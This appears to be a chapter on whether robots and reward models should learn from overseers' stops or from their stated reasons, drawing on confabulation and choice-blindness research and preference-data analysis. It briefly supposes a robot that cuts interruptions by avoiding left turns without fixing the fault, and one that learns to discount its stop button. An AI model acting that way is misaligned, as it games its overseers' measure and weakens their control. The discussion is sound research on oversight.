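A stated reason can be worse than none when the overseer responds to a cue the agent can't detect. Suppose a robot's bearing grinds on 50 of 1,000 trips. The robot has no microphone, and nothing in its camera footage or logs distinguishes those trips from the rest. The overseer stops the robot each time she hears the noise.

A learner that gets only the stops sees a 5% chance of interruption wherever the robot goes. In a small sample it may connect the stops with some accidental feature, such as a blue crate, but with enough trips these connections should fade. The learner then has nothing definite to change. (A penalty as severe as the one in *ReIL* could still teach the robot something bad, which is that standing still is the only reliable way to avoid being stopped.)

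If the overseer explains the stops by saying "It was going too fast", the robot has 50 examples in which an ordinary speed is labelled too fast. It slows down, but if the bearing still grinds, she stops it again, perhaps with the same explanation. More data would have weakened the accidental connections, but it strengthens the one between speed and being stopped, because she gives that reason every time.

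Sometimes the hidden cue correlates with something the robot can record. If the bearing grinds mainly on left turns, the robot will connect the stops with left turns whether or not anyone gives a reason. It may then take longer routes to avoid turning left. That would reduce the stops without repairing the bearing, and an engineer who looked only at the number of stops would think the training had worked.

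An honest answer isn't much easier for the robot to use. If the overseer says the bearing was grinding, she has nothing to box on the camera picture, and a box-based system that ran anyway would blur the whole picture. An agent that tries to predict her sentence can learn only that she says it after about one trip in twenty, because nothing it observes shows which trips those will be. Her answer is useful mainly to a person, who can replace the bearing or give the robot a microphone.

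## Reasons that were not the cause but may still be worth teaching

A reason that did not cause a decision can still be a good guide to later ones. Bortolotti gives the example of a company director who hires Tim rather than Arya and explains that Tim was more confident and had more relevant experience. In fact the candidates were equal on both counts, and the director chose Tim because of an unconscious bias against non-white applicants. Her explanation has a precision of zero, since neither reason she gave affected her choice. But confidence and experience are better grounds for hiring than race, so a program that learned her stated criteria would choose better than one that learned from her decisions.

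That works only if the program learns from the criteria she gave and ignores what she said about the candidates. If it also learns from her claim that Arya had less experience, it will learn to underrate CVs like Arya's, so her explanation will reintroduce the bias.

### Learning from one's own habits

Cushman makes a more general case for made-up reasons. People act on instinct, habit and social norms as well as on reasoning. Those three usually serve them well, because natural selection, past rewards and cultural evolution have shaped them, but they don't take the form of beliefs and aims that a person could reason with. Someone who acts on instinct and then invents a reason for it may capture part of what makes the instinct useful in a belief she can apply elsewhere.

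In one of his examples, a woman recoils from a snake without knowing that many snakes are venomous. When she asks herself why, she concludes that snakes are dangerous. This belief did not cause the recoil, but it is true, and it applies in situations where she would not have recoiled. He calls such beliefs useful fictions.

The woman could also have concluded that snakes shoot crossbows, which would explain her recoil equally well. Cushman's answer is that people weigh possible explanations roughly as Bayes' rule requires:

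P(*d*, *b* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *d*, *b*) P(*d*, *b*)

Here *a* is the act, and *d* and *b* are the desires and beliefs that might explain it. The first factor on the right is how likely a rational person with those desires and beliefs would be to act that way. The second is how plausible those desires and beliefs were to begin with, which rules out the crossbows. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people name whichever cause seems plausible. Nisbett and Wilson treat the habit as a source of error, while Cushman thinks it is beneficial on average.

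In Cushman's examples, though, people generally know what they reacted to. The woman knows it was the snake, and is wrong only in thinking that a belief about snakes came first. Similarly, an overseer might stop a robot by reflex because its stack is leaning, then say that the crates could have fallen on someone. She may not have thought that when she pressed the button, but she has named the feature that made her press it, so her answer doesn't count as a mismatch. Cushman's argument is a good reason to keep answers like hers.

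Weighing the candidate explanations sensibly is little help if the real cause isn't among them. An overseer might step in because a robot's bearing is grinding, without registering the noise, and say that the robot was going too fast. Her reflex may well contain a lesson, perhaps that robots that grind tend to drop things, but her explanation blames the speed.

### Objections and replies

In a commentary on Cushman's article, Stephen Weinberg and Jonathan Weinberg point out that people tend to see behaviour as rational, so they will consider only explanations that make it look rational. Some influences on behaviour, such as a tendency to favour whatever comes first or last, have no wisdom in them to recover. For example, a stocking shopper who picks the rightmost pair because of its position and then decides it must be sheerer has learned nothing true from the choice.

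The Weinbergs also doubt that habits are a good guide where people get little feedback, as when saving for retirement. Overseers have an unusual version of this problem, because stopping a robot prevents them from finding out whether it would have hit anyone. Nobody gets hurt whether or not the stop was necessary, so an overseer's habits can drift a long way without being corrected by experience. Cushman accepts that the world now changes faster than it did when people learned to rationalize, but he suggests that people may adjust from moment to moment how far they trust their intuitions.

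Several critics object that most rationalization is self-serving. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that if rationalization had evolved to improve decisions, it should not matter much who is listening. Yet experiments have found that people are less inclined to rationalize things they did in private. When researchers asked people to justify their choices, participants in Hong Kong became more likely to pick a compromise option and Americans became less likely to, each group moving towards what its own culture approves of.

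In his reply, Cushman accepts a distinction between "self-serving" rationalization, which makes the speaker look good, and "self-benefitting" rationalization, which improves later reasoning. He concedes that the self-serving kind is more typical and says that the same mental process may produce both. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to train a robot on such reasons, because an overseer telling her manager why she halted the line has an audience and something to lose, and both favour self-serving rationalization.

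Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer think rationalization is rare. They note that in the holiday experiment, people who wrongly believed they had chosen a destination raised their rating of it by only 0.08 points on a six-point scale. Cushman, who gives the figure as 0.06, replies that the choice was effectively random, so participants had nothing to learn from it, whereas a traveller who feels drawn to Greece without knowing why might learn something by asking herself why. That is a fair defence, but it means the best-controlled experiments can't show the benefit he describes. He says future experiments should explore how often, if at all, the helpful kind of rationalization happens.

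His best evidence comes from work that Wim De Neys describes in another commentary. People sometimes solve a well-known trick arithmetic problem by intuition, can't immediately say why their answer is right, and then work out a sound explanation. Unlike an arithmetic answer, though, an overseer's decision to stop an agent usually can't be checked, for the reason just given.

Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach also object that a habit that works already rests on a belief, and that people just admit it when a habit misfires. For example, someone who switches on the light in a sleeping baby's room says that she forgot about the baby. Cushman answers that some habits come from past rewards alone, with no belief behind them. Either way, an overseer who can say "force of habit" has given an unusually useful answer, because the engineer then knows not to build a rule on that stop.

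### Reasons as commitments

Bortolotti makes a more limited claim than Cushman. She accepts that everyday confabulation misleads people about themselves and often comes with further false beliefs, such as the director's belief that Arya lacked confidence. But she argues that it also helps people see themselves as competent and fairly consistent, which keeps them motivated. She cites a study of job-hunting graduates in which those who played down how much their preferences had changed did better at getting desirable offers.

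A robot gains nothing from its overseer's self-confidence, but two of Bortolotti's other points matter for training. First, giving a reason starts a conversation in which other people can object to it, whereas "I chose at random" tends to end the discussion. She grants that "I don't know" can work equally well if listeners take it to mean that there is still an answer to find. Second, a reason given for a past choice can also affect later ones. After saying that she values experience, the director may start to pay more attention to it.

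Altay and Mercier argue that a person who offers a reason tells her listeners that she shares their values and will keep following them, and that her reputation suffers if she doesn't. On this view, an overseer who says she stopped a robot because it was too close to people is partly promising to stop it for the same reason in future. An engineer could therefore treat the reason as a rule she endorses, even if it doesn't accurately explain why she stopped the robot this time.

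### When stops and reasons follow different rules

However, the robot still has to work under the same overseer. Suppose she watches 1,000 trips and stops all 200 in which the robot is carrying a stack more than two metres high. Tall stacks make her uneasy, though she hasn't noticed. Each time, she says the robot could have hurt someone, so an engineer writes a rule that robots must stay at least two metres from people. On 100 of the 1,000 trips, the robot came closer than that, and tall stacks were no more common on those trips than on the others. The table shows what happens over the next 1,000 trips if training works perfectly.

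| What the robot learns from | Stops | Passes within two metres of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (as before) | 200 | 100 |
| Her reasons | 200 | 0 |
| Her stops | 0 | 100 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The robot that follows her reasons exactly gets stopped as often as before, and each time she gives a reason it already obeys. The robot that learns from her stops gives up tall stacks and is never interrupted, but it still brushes past people. She let 80 of the 100 close passes go by, so only her reasons could have taught it to keep away.

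A robot that learns both rules makes more trips. If every tall load now takes two, 1,000 deliveries take 1,200 trips. The extra trips are justified if tall stacks are dangerous, but wasteful if the overseer's unease comes from an earlier job where the pallets were weaker. An engineer could combine the two rules by penalizing the robot for each stop and each close pass, but would then have to decide how many stops one close pass is worth.

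Telling the robot that some stops are mistakes also carries a risk. If it learns that its overseer's reasons are a better guide than her interventions, it may start to discount the stop button. But obeying a stop is separate from learning from it, so a designer can require the robot to halt every time while leaving some of the stops out of its training.

### How explaining changes people

An overseer's stops might begin to match the reasons she gives, even if the engineer does nothing, if people come to care about the things they have said they care about. Choice-blindness experiments have tested something similar by secretly swapping people's choices, asking them to explain the swapped choice, and later asking what they prefer.

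Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, found that people rated a rejected face more highly after being led to believe they had chosen it. Taya and colleagues point out that participants rated the faces straight after the swap, always with the supposedly chosen face first, so anyone who gave the first face the higher score would have produced the effect. The effect was still there when people rated the faces again later in random order, but they may have been repeating their earlier ratings.

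Taya and colleagues therefore collected all their ratings in a separate task, typically about six minutes after the choices, and showed the faces one at a time in random order. Twenty-five of the participants rated the faces again online about two weeks later. The table shows how much higher, on average, people rated the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of each person's ratings.

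| | Chose without explaining | Explained their real choice | Explained a swapped choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| About two weeks later | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Explaining a real choice strengthened people's preference for the face they had chosen, and explaining a swapped one weakened it by a similar amount. Even after a swap, people on average still preferred their original choice. They preferred the rejected face in 24% of the swapped pairs and 15% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. There was no sign of an effect after two weeks, though a study of 25 people could miss a small one. It is also unclear how much the explaining contributed, because people who explained a choice also saw one of the faces again, labelled as their choice.

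Political opinions may shift for longer. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, altered people's survey answers and found that their opinions were still shifted a week later. The shift was larger among people who had argued for the altered answers than among those who had only confirmed them, which suggests that giving reasons contributes to the shift.

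Voting intentions are harder to change. An earlier Swedish experiment had changed them, but Rieznik and colleagues could not repeat this in Argentina. Their online survey told people, whatever they had answered, that their views were closer to those of the candidate they opposed. Afterwards, 5% of those whose answers had been altered changed their intended vote, compared with 3.9% of those whose answers had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the street version, people mostly said that they felt too strongly to vote for the other side, or that the questions had left out what they cared about.

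An overseer who has just said "too close to people" may therefore watch distances more carefully for a while. The evidence gives little reason to expect this effect to last, or to override a reflex she has practised for years. That evidence also concerns judgments about faces and opinions, which are very different from decisions to press a stop button, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested how explaining one intervention affects the next.

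Any change may also be for the worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, asked some students to analyse why they liked or disliked several jams before rating them. Their ratings agreed less with those of trained experts than the ratings of students who had simply tasted the jams. This fits the suggestion by Wilson, Lisle and their colleagues that people who analyse their reasons concentrate on features that are easy to cite. Altay and Mercier cite a study in which people who had to justify their decisions made choices that were worse by practical standards but that they thought were easier to defend.

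If overseers respond in the same way, asking for a reason after every stop could teach them to stop robots only for things they can explain. Their reasons would then match their stops more often, but they might no longer react to the grinding bearing. An engineer watching the mismatch rate would think they had improved.

### Which of the two to teach

If a designer teaches the robot what triggers corrections, people will interrupt it less. The robot will pick up some skill that nobody can put into words, like that of the nurses who recognized infections before tests detected them, but it will also pick up the hiring director's bias and any habits left over from an earlier job. Teaching it what overseers endorse instead produces rules that anyone can read and argue about, but leaves out whatever the overseers know and can't explain.

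Whether a robot should learn from an overseer's stops or from her stated reasons depends largely on why she is there. If the aim is for people to feel comfortable around the robot, her unease about tall stacks matters in itself, and the robot should learn from her stops even if the stacks are safe. If she is there to prevent injuries, or to hire fairly, her reactions are only evidence of what is safe or fair, and her stated rules may be better evidence. In his reply, Cushman similarly suggests that when habit and reasoning conflict within one mind, the one more likely to be right should correct the other. Someone has to judge which that is, and an overseer's confidence in her explanation is a poor basis for deciding.

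A remark made seconds after a stop also differs from a rule endorsed on reflection. The overseer said that the robot could have hurt someone, but the figure of two metres came from the engineer. She might reject that figure if she learned that she had let 80 closer passes go by. If she learned about the tall stacks, she might also decide that they were what she should have been worried about.

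## Ways to test a stated reason before using it

In the example of the 100 stops, the overseer gave "too near" as her reason 58 times, but speed was the real cause in 28 of those cases. An engineer who has only her answers can't tell which 28 are wrong, or even that any are. Finding out takes extra evidence, and the ways of getting it differ in the resources they require and in what they can reveal.

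### Replaying the scene

The most direct test is to run the scene again with one feature changed and see whether the overseer still steps in. The engineer rebuilds the 58 scenes in a simulator from the robot's logs, lowers the robot's speed to normal in each, and has the overseer watch them with a stop button. Speed was a cause of her original stop if she now lets the scene pass, but not if she stops the robot again. A perfectly consistent overseer would let 28 scenes pass and stop the other 30.

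Moving the person further away would test the reason she gave, and the results would be reversed, with 30 passes and 28 stops. The engineer needs both versions because moving the person shows only that 28 answers are wrong, and lowering the speed is what reveals the right answer.

Real overseers sometimes let a scene pass that they stopped before, even when nothing has changed. The engineer therefore has to replay the scenes unaltered as well. Let *r* be the share of unaltered scenes that she stops again, *a* the share of ordinary, harmless scenes that she stops, and *s* the share of slowed-down scenes that she stops. If speed caused a share *f* of the original stops, then

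*s* = *fa* + (1 − *f*)*r*

*f* = (*r* − *s*) / (*r* − *a*)

If she repeats 80% of her stops and also stops 10% of harmless scenes, she will stop about 27 of the 58 slowed-down scenes, or 46%. The formula then gives 48%, or 28 of the 58. With 58 replays of each kind, this estimate could be off by about nine scenes either way by chance. The engineer also no longer knows exactly which answers are wrong, because about 6 of the 31 scenes she lets pass will be nearness stops she happened not to repeat.

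Even so, replays give the number the engineer needs to correct her answers. If they also confirm her 42 "too fast" answers, speed caused 70 stops, and she blamed nearness for 28 of them, or 40%.

A repeat rate of 80% may be optimistic. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the conference version of their work on inconsistent ratings, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that when people rated the harmfulness of two prompts with the same meaning, only 71% of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale. Demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in consistency between annotators, so an engineer would have to measure each overseer's repeat rate instead of predicting it from such traits. Ghafouri and colleagues say full retesting is expensive and suggest repeating a small subset of items, though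 how small it can be is an open question.

It is unclear how well replayed stops predict live ones. Nobody can get hurt in a replay, so the overseer may let more pass, or she may stop more because she has nothing else to do. She may also remember saying "too near" and watch distances more closely than she did originally, which would make her stated reason look more accurate than it was. Waiting a few weeks and mixing in unfamiliar scenes would reduce this problem. A simulator can reproduce only what the robot recorded, so if she stopped a robot because its bearing was grinding, she will probably let an unaltered but silent replay pass. If she rarely repeats a group of stops but still stops the obvious dangers, that suggests the recordings lack something she reacted to.

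When the output is text, a developer can test a stated reason by editing the answer instead of rebuilding a scene in a simulator. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining reward models, uses a language model to remove one named feature from an answer while preserving unrelated content as much as possible. The model first edits the phrases that show the feature, edits more widely only if the feature would still be clearly present, and returns nothing if it can't make a suitable edit. If an annotator says she preferred an answer for its clear list of steps, a developer could remove the list and ask her to compare the answers again. Editing text takes much less work than using a simulator, but it is harder to change only one thing, because removing a list usually alters the answer's length and tone too.

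### Fitting a model to many decisions

If replays are too expensive, the engineer can use a large number of the overseer's decisions to estimate what she reacts to, then compare the result with her stated reasons. This method, called policy capturing, requires data on the trips she let pass as well as those she stopped.

Morris and colleagues needed about 100 choices to measure one person's weights on nine attributes, and Evans and colleagues used 130 cases for 13 cues. Both studies used about ten decisions per feature. At that rate, 50 scenes might be enough for the five unusual features in the warehouse, if the engineer designs the scenes so that the features vary independently and the overseer steps in during about half of them.

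Ordinary trips are much less informative. If she stops one trip in twenty, the engineer learns about a fifth as much from each trip as from one she was equally likely to stop or let pass (0.05 × 0.95 compared with 0.5 × 0.5). If fast robots usually have leaning stacks, with a correlation of 0.9 between speed and lean, separating their effects takes another 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about five, times as many trips. The engineer would then need roughly 1,400 ordinary trips to learn as much as from 50 scenes.

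Fitted weights describe only her habits, so they would show that speed matters more to her than her answers suggest, but not which "too near" answers to throw out.

The method fails when the overseer reacted to something that wasn't recorded, such as a grinding bearing, and collecting more trips doesn't help. If the bearing grinds on left turns, the model will attribute her interventions to the left turns. An overseer who correctly says "the bearing was grinding" will then appear to be wrong, while one who says "it was turning left" will appear to know her own reasons.

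### Finding the features in preference data

With preference data, there is also no list of the features that might matter in a piece of text. *What's In My Human Feedback?* learns the list from the data. For each pair of answers, a program turns both into numbers that represent their meaning and subtracts one set from the other. The sparse autoencoder learns its 32 features from these differences. For each feature, a language model looks at five pairs that show it strongly and describes what distinguishes the answers. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed this test.

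For each remaining feature, Movva and colleagues estimated how it related to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*α* + *βz* + *γℓ*)))

Here *z* is how much more answer A shows the feature than answer B, and *ℓ* is the difference in length, which the researchers included because people often prefer longer answers. The constant *α* and the weights *β* and *γ* come from the data. Each calculation includes only one feature besides length, so two features that usually occur together will both seem to affect people's preferences, as speed and leaning stacks would.

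They applied the method to seven datasets: HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF, Tulu 3, Reddit comments, and votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. The table lists some of the features they found, with the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning for each.

| Dataset | Feature of answers that won more often | Feature of answers that won less often |
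|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset (+17) | Recommending less-visited places (−7) |

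Preferences often conflicted between datasets. Informal language, for example, helped an answer on Reddit but counted heavily against it in PRISM. Many of the refusals that LMArena's users voted against were correct refusals of toxic requests. Reversing up to 1,000 of these votes before training a reward model raised its score on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% without hurting its other abilities. Guessing would score 25%.

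The method also offers an easy first check on a stated reason. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can measure a preference only for features on which the two answers differ. If an annotator says she chose an answer because it was polite, but the other was just as polite, politeness can't be why she chose it. Movva and colleagues' comparison with annotators' written explanations was a lenient check of this kind.

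A dataset's overall weights are a poor test of one person's reasons. In Community Alignment, answers written in paragraphs instead of bullet points were 48 points less likely to win, yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. An annotator who says she liked the flowing prose may be right about herself, even though her reason contradicts the overall pattern. The researchers also fitted separate weights for individual annotators, using up to 16 conversations each, which predicted their other choices slightly better. Comparing each annotator's explanations with her own weights would be a fairer test, but it would need many more choices from each person.

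### Asking someone else to guess

An easier way to test an overseer's stated reasons is to show the same records to people who didn't make the decisions and ask them to guess her reasons. If their guesses are as accurate as her own account, her explanations add little to the record. Morris and colleagues found that choosers identified their reasons more accurately than paid strangers who had seen all the same choices, so asking the choosers was worthwhile in that case.

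The comparison needs an independent measure of the truth, such as replays or fitted weights. Total accuracy can also understate how useful the overseer's reasons are. She gives the right reason for 72 of her 100 stops, while an observer who always guessed "too fast" would be right for 70. But her "too fast" answers are always right, so they show the engineer particular stops that were made for speed, which an observer who always gives the same answer can't do. A fairer measure is how much her answers improve on the observers' best guess for each stop.

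Observers cost about as much working time as the overseers they match, and they should see only what came before the stop.

Agreement between the overseer and observers is ambiguous. If both say she stopped the robot because it was heading for a colleague, they are probably right. If both say the robot was too near when its speed was the cause, they may share an idea of what sounds like a good reason. Disagreement can be more useful. An overseer who mentions a grinding noise that no observer mentions may have invented it, but she was there and may have heard it, and checking the bearing takes only a few minutes.

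### Planting the wrong record

Choice-blindness experiments suggest another test, in which people see a false record of their own decision and are asked to explain it. In Wu's study of annotators, which could serve as a template, the server decided in advance which pages to swap and never sent the plan to the participant's computer. Participants later read an explanation of the deception and could withdraw their data. A manager could test overseers this way by attaching somebody else's stop to four of every 20 clips in a review session.

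When people let a swap pass, their justifications were indistinguishable from ordinary ones in length and timing, so a developer reading them would have little chance of spotting them. But the test is bad at identifying unreliable individuals, since 39 of the 50 annotators let all four swaps pass. And an overseer who rejects the wrong clip has shown that she remembers the stop, but she may still not know why she made it.

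Silence is also hard to interpret, because some people notice a swap and say nothing. Announcing the test may solve this. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, a doctoral thesis from Lund, reports that people still miss swaps even when the instructions tell them to look. Someone who knows that some clips are wrong has no reason to keep quiet about one, so the swaps she lets pass are more likely to be real misses. She will also be more alert than usual, so an announced test probably overstates how well she does in ordinary work.

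Announcing the test also removes most of the ethical objection. Employees can't refuse their manager as easily as online volunteers can refuse to take part in a deceptive study. An overseer who finds out that her employer has been falsifying her records may also stop trusting those records, including the ones that warn of real faults. Explaining a swapped choice can shift a person's later preferences, at least briefly. Announced or not, managers should run the test away from live work and keep the resulting explanations out of the training data.

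### Changing the question

Asking better questions may prevent some false reasons. The simplest change is to ask sooner, which can get an answer before the memory fades. But the stocking shoppers explained their choices at once and still never mentioned the stockings' position.

An overseer could also think aloud while she watches, so that her thoughts are recorded before she stops the robot. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) shows how to do this with many people, using software to transcribe what they say and a language model to turn the transcripts into diagrams of their reasoning. The paper acknowledges the concern that thinking aloud may change how people solve a task. This matters more for an overseer, because talking may slow her down when she needs to stop the robot. She is also unlikely to mention everything she sees, so a cue missing from the recording may still have been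 a cause.

Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which allowing "I don't know" as an answer greatly shifted the distribution of answers. That doesn't show that the remaining answers are more accurate. If the overseer switched to "I don't know" equally often whatever the real cause, nearness would still be the stated reason in 58% of her remaining answers. If she did so for half of her 28 wrong answers and none of the right ones, nearness would be the stated reason in 44 of the remaining 86, or 51%, which is closer to the true 30% but still far above it.

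The strongest evidence for changing the question comes from a version of the face-swapping experiment in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013). The experimenter followed the original procedure for most choices, but for one of each person's three swaps, handed back the photograph face down and interviewed them before they turned it over. The interviewer asked them to return to the moment of choosing and describe what they were seeing, hearing and feeling, and steered them back to that moment if they began to justify the choice or talk about their general tastes.

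People who had this interview detected 80% of the swaps. The figure in the original experiment was about 20%, leaving out everything after a person's first detection. A fairer comparison is the 28% detected when people could look at the faces for as long as they liked, as they could in the interview study. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes with the right guidance.

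The result supports the narrower conclusion that someone who has just spent several minutes describing a face is much more likely to notice that the photograph shows a different one. She may have remembered her choice better without learning anything about what caused it. The method also requires a trained interviewer, who could not question an overseer after every stop.

A shorter version might still be useful. The manager could ask the overseer "What were you looking at just before you pressed the button?" and "Did you hear anything?" before asking why. What she looked at may not be what made her step in, so her answers are only candidates to replay. But asking these questions first gives her a chance to mention the bearing before she settles on an explanation that leaves it out.

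### Why confidence is a poor filter

Asking overseers how sure they are of their reasons and discarding the doubtful ones would be easier, but it may not filter out made-up reasons. When experimenters swapped the face people had chosen for another, people explained the choice with as much certainty as they explained their real choices. In the EEG experiment by Rebouillat and colleagues, among reports that followed a false cue, the confident ones were less accurate, though decoding errors may partly explain this.

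A respectable reason also feels right whether or not it was the cause, so an overseer may be most sure of her "too near" answers. Discarding the answers she is less sure of would then remove some of her accurate "too fast" answers and make the bias worse.

Morris and colleagues note that people's confidence in their choices often tracks how good those choices were. It may therefore be worth asking overseers how sure they are that an agent needed stopping, even though it probably isn't worth asking how sure they are of their reason for stopping it.

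### Combining reasons with behaviour

Even an unreliable reason can be informative when combined with what the person did. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used language models to search for mathematical models of how individuals choose between risky options. When the search also used recordings of people thinking aloud, the resulting models were significantly better at predicting choices held out from the search than models based on behaviour alone. The type of model also changed for 69.4% of participants, mostly from models that compare the options explicitly to models that combine everything into one overall value.

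The better predictions are the more important result, because they suggest a test that needs no replays. If adding an overseer's reasons to the model helps it predict unseen stops, the reasons contain real information. The change in the type of model is weaker evidence, because the new models might also reflect how people like to describe their thinking, although Xie and colleagues argue that think-aloud data can identify mechanisms that behaviour can't.

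*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains a robot's reward model on people's choices and their explanations in ordinary language, so that the model relies less on accidental patterns in the choices. The method treats the explanations as information about what caused the choices. If someone gives "too near" as the reason for a choice that depended on speed, the method could strengthen an accidental pattern.

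An engineer who has measured an overseer's errors can allow for them. Suppose that a model fitted to her past decisions gives a probability *p* that speed caused a particular stop, and that nearness is the only alternative. She always says "too near" when nearness was the cause, and 40% of the time when speed was. If she says "too near", Bayes' rule gives

P(speed | "too near") = 0.4*p* / (0.4*p* + 1 − *p*)

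If the robot was going fast and the nearest person was five metres away, *p* might be 0.9. The formula then gives a 78% probability that speed was the cause, despite her answer. If the scene was ambiguous and *p* was 0.5, her answer lowers that probability to 29%. Her stated reason therefore matters more when her past behaviour doesn't clearly point to one cause. A "too fast" answer is conclusive, because she never gives that reason when she stops the robot for being too near someone.

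The calculation assumes that her 40% error rate is the same in every scene, which is doubtful. She may be more likely to blame nearness when a person is clearly visible, and the engineer would need more replays to find out. The calculation also divides all the probability between speed and nearness, even if the bearing caused the stop. The engineer should therefore reserve some probability for causes the robot didn't record, and more when the overseer doesn't repeat the stop in an unaltered replay.
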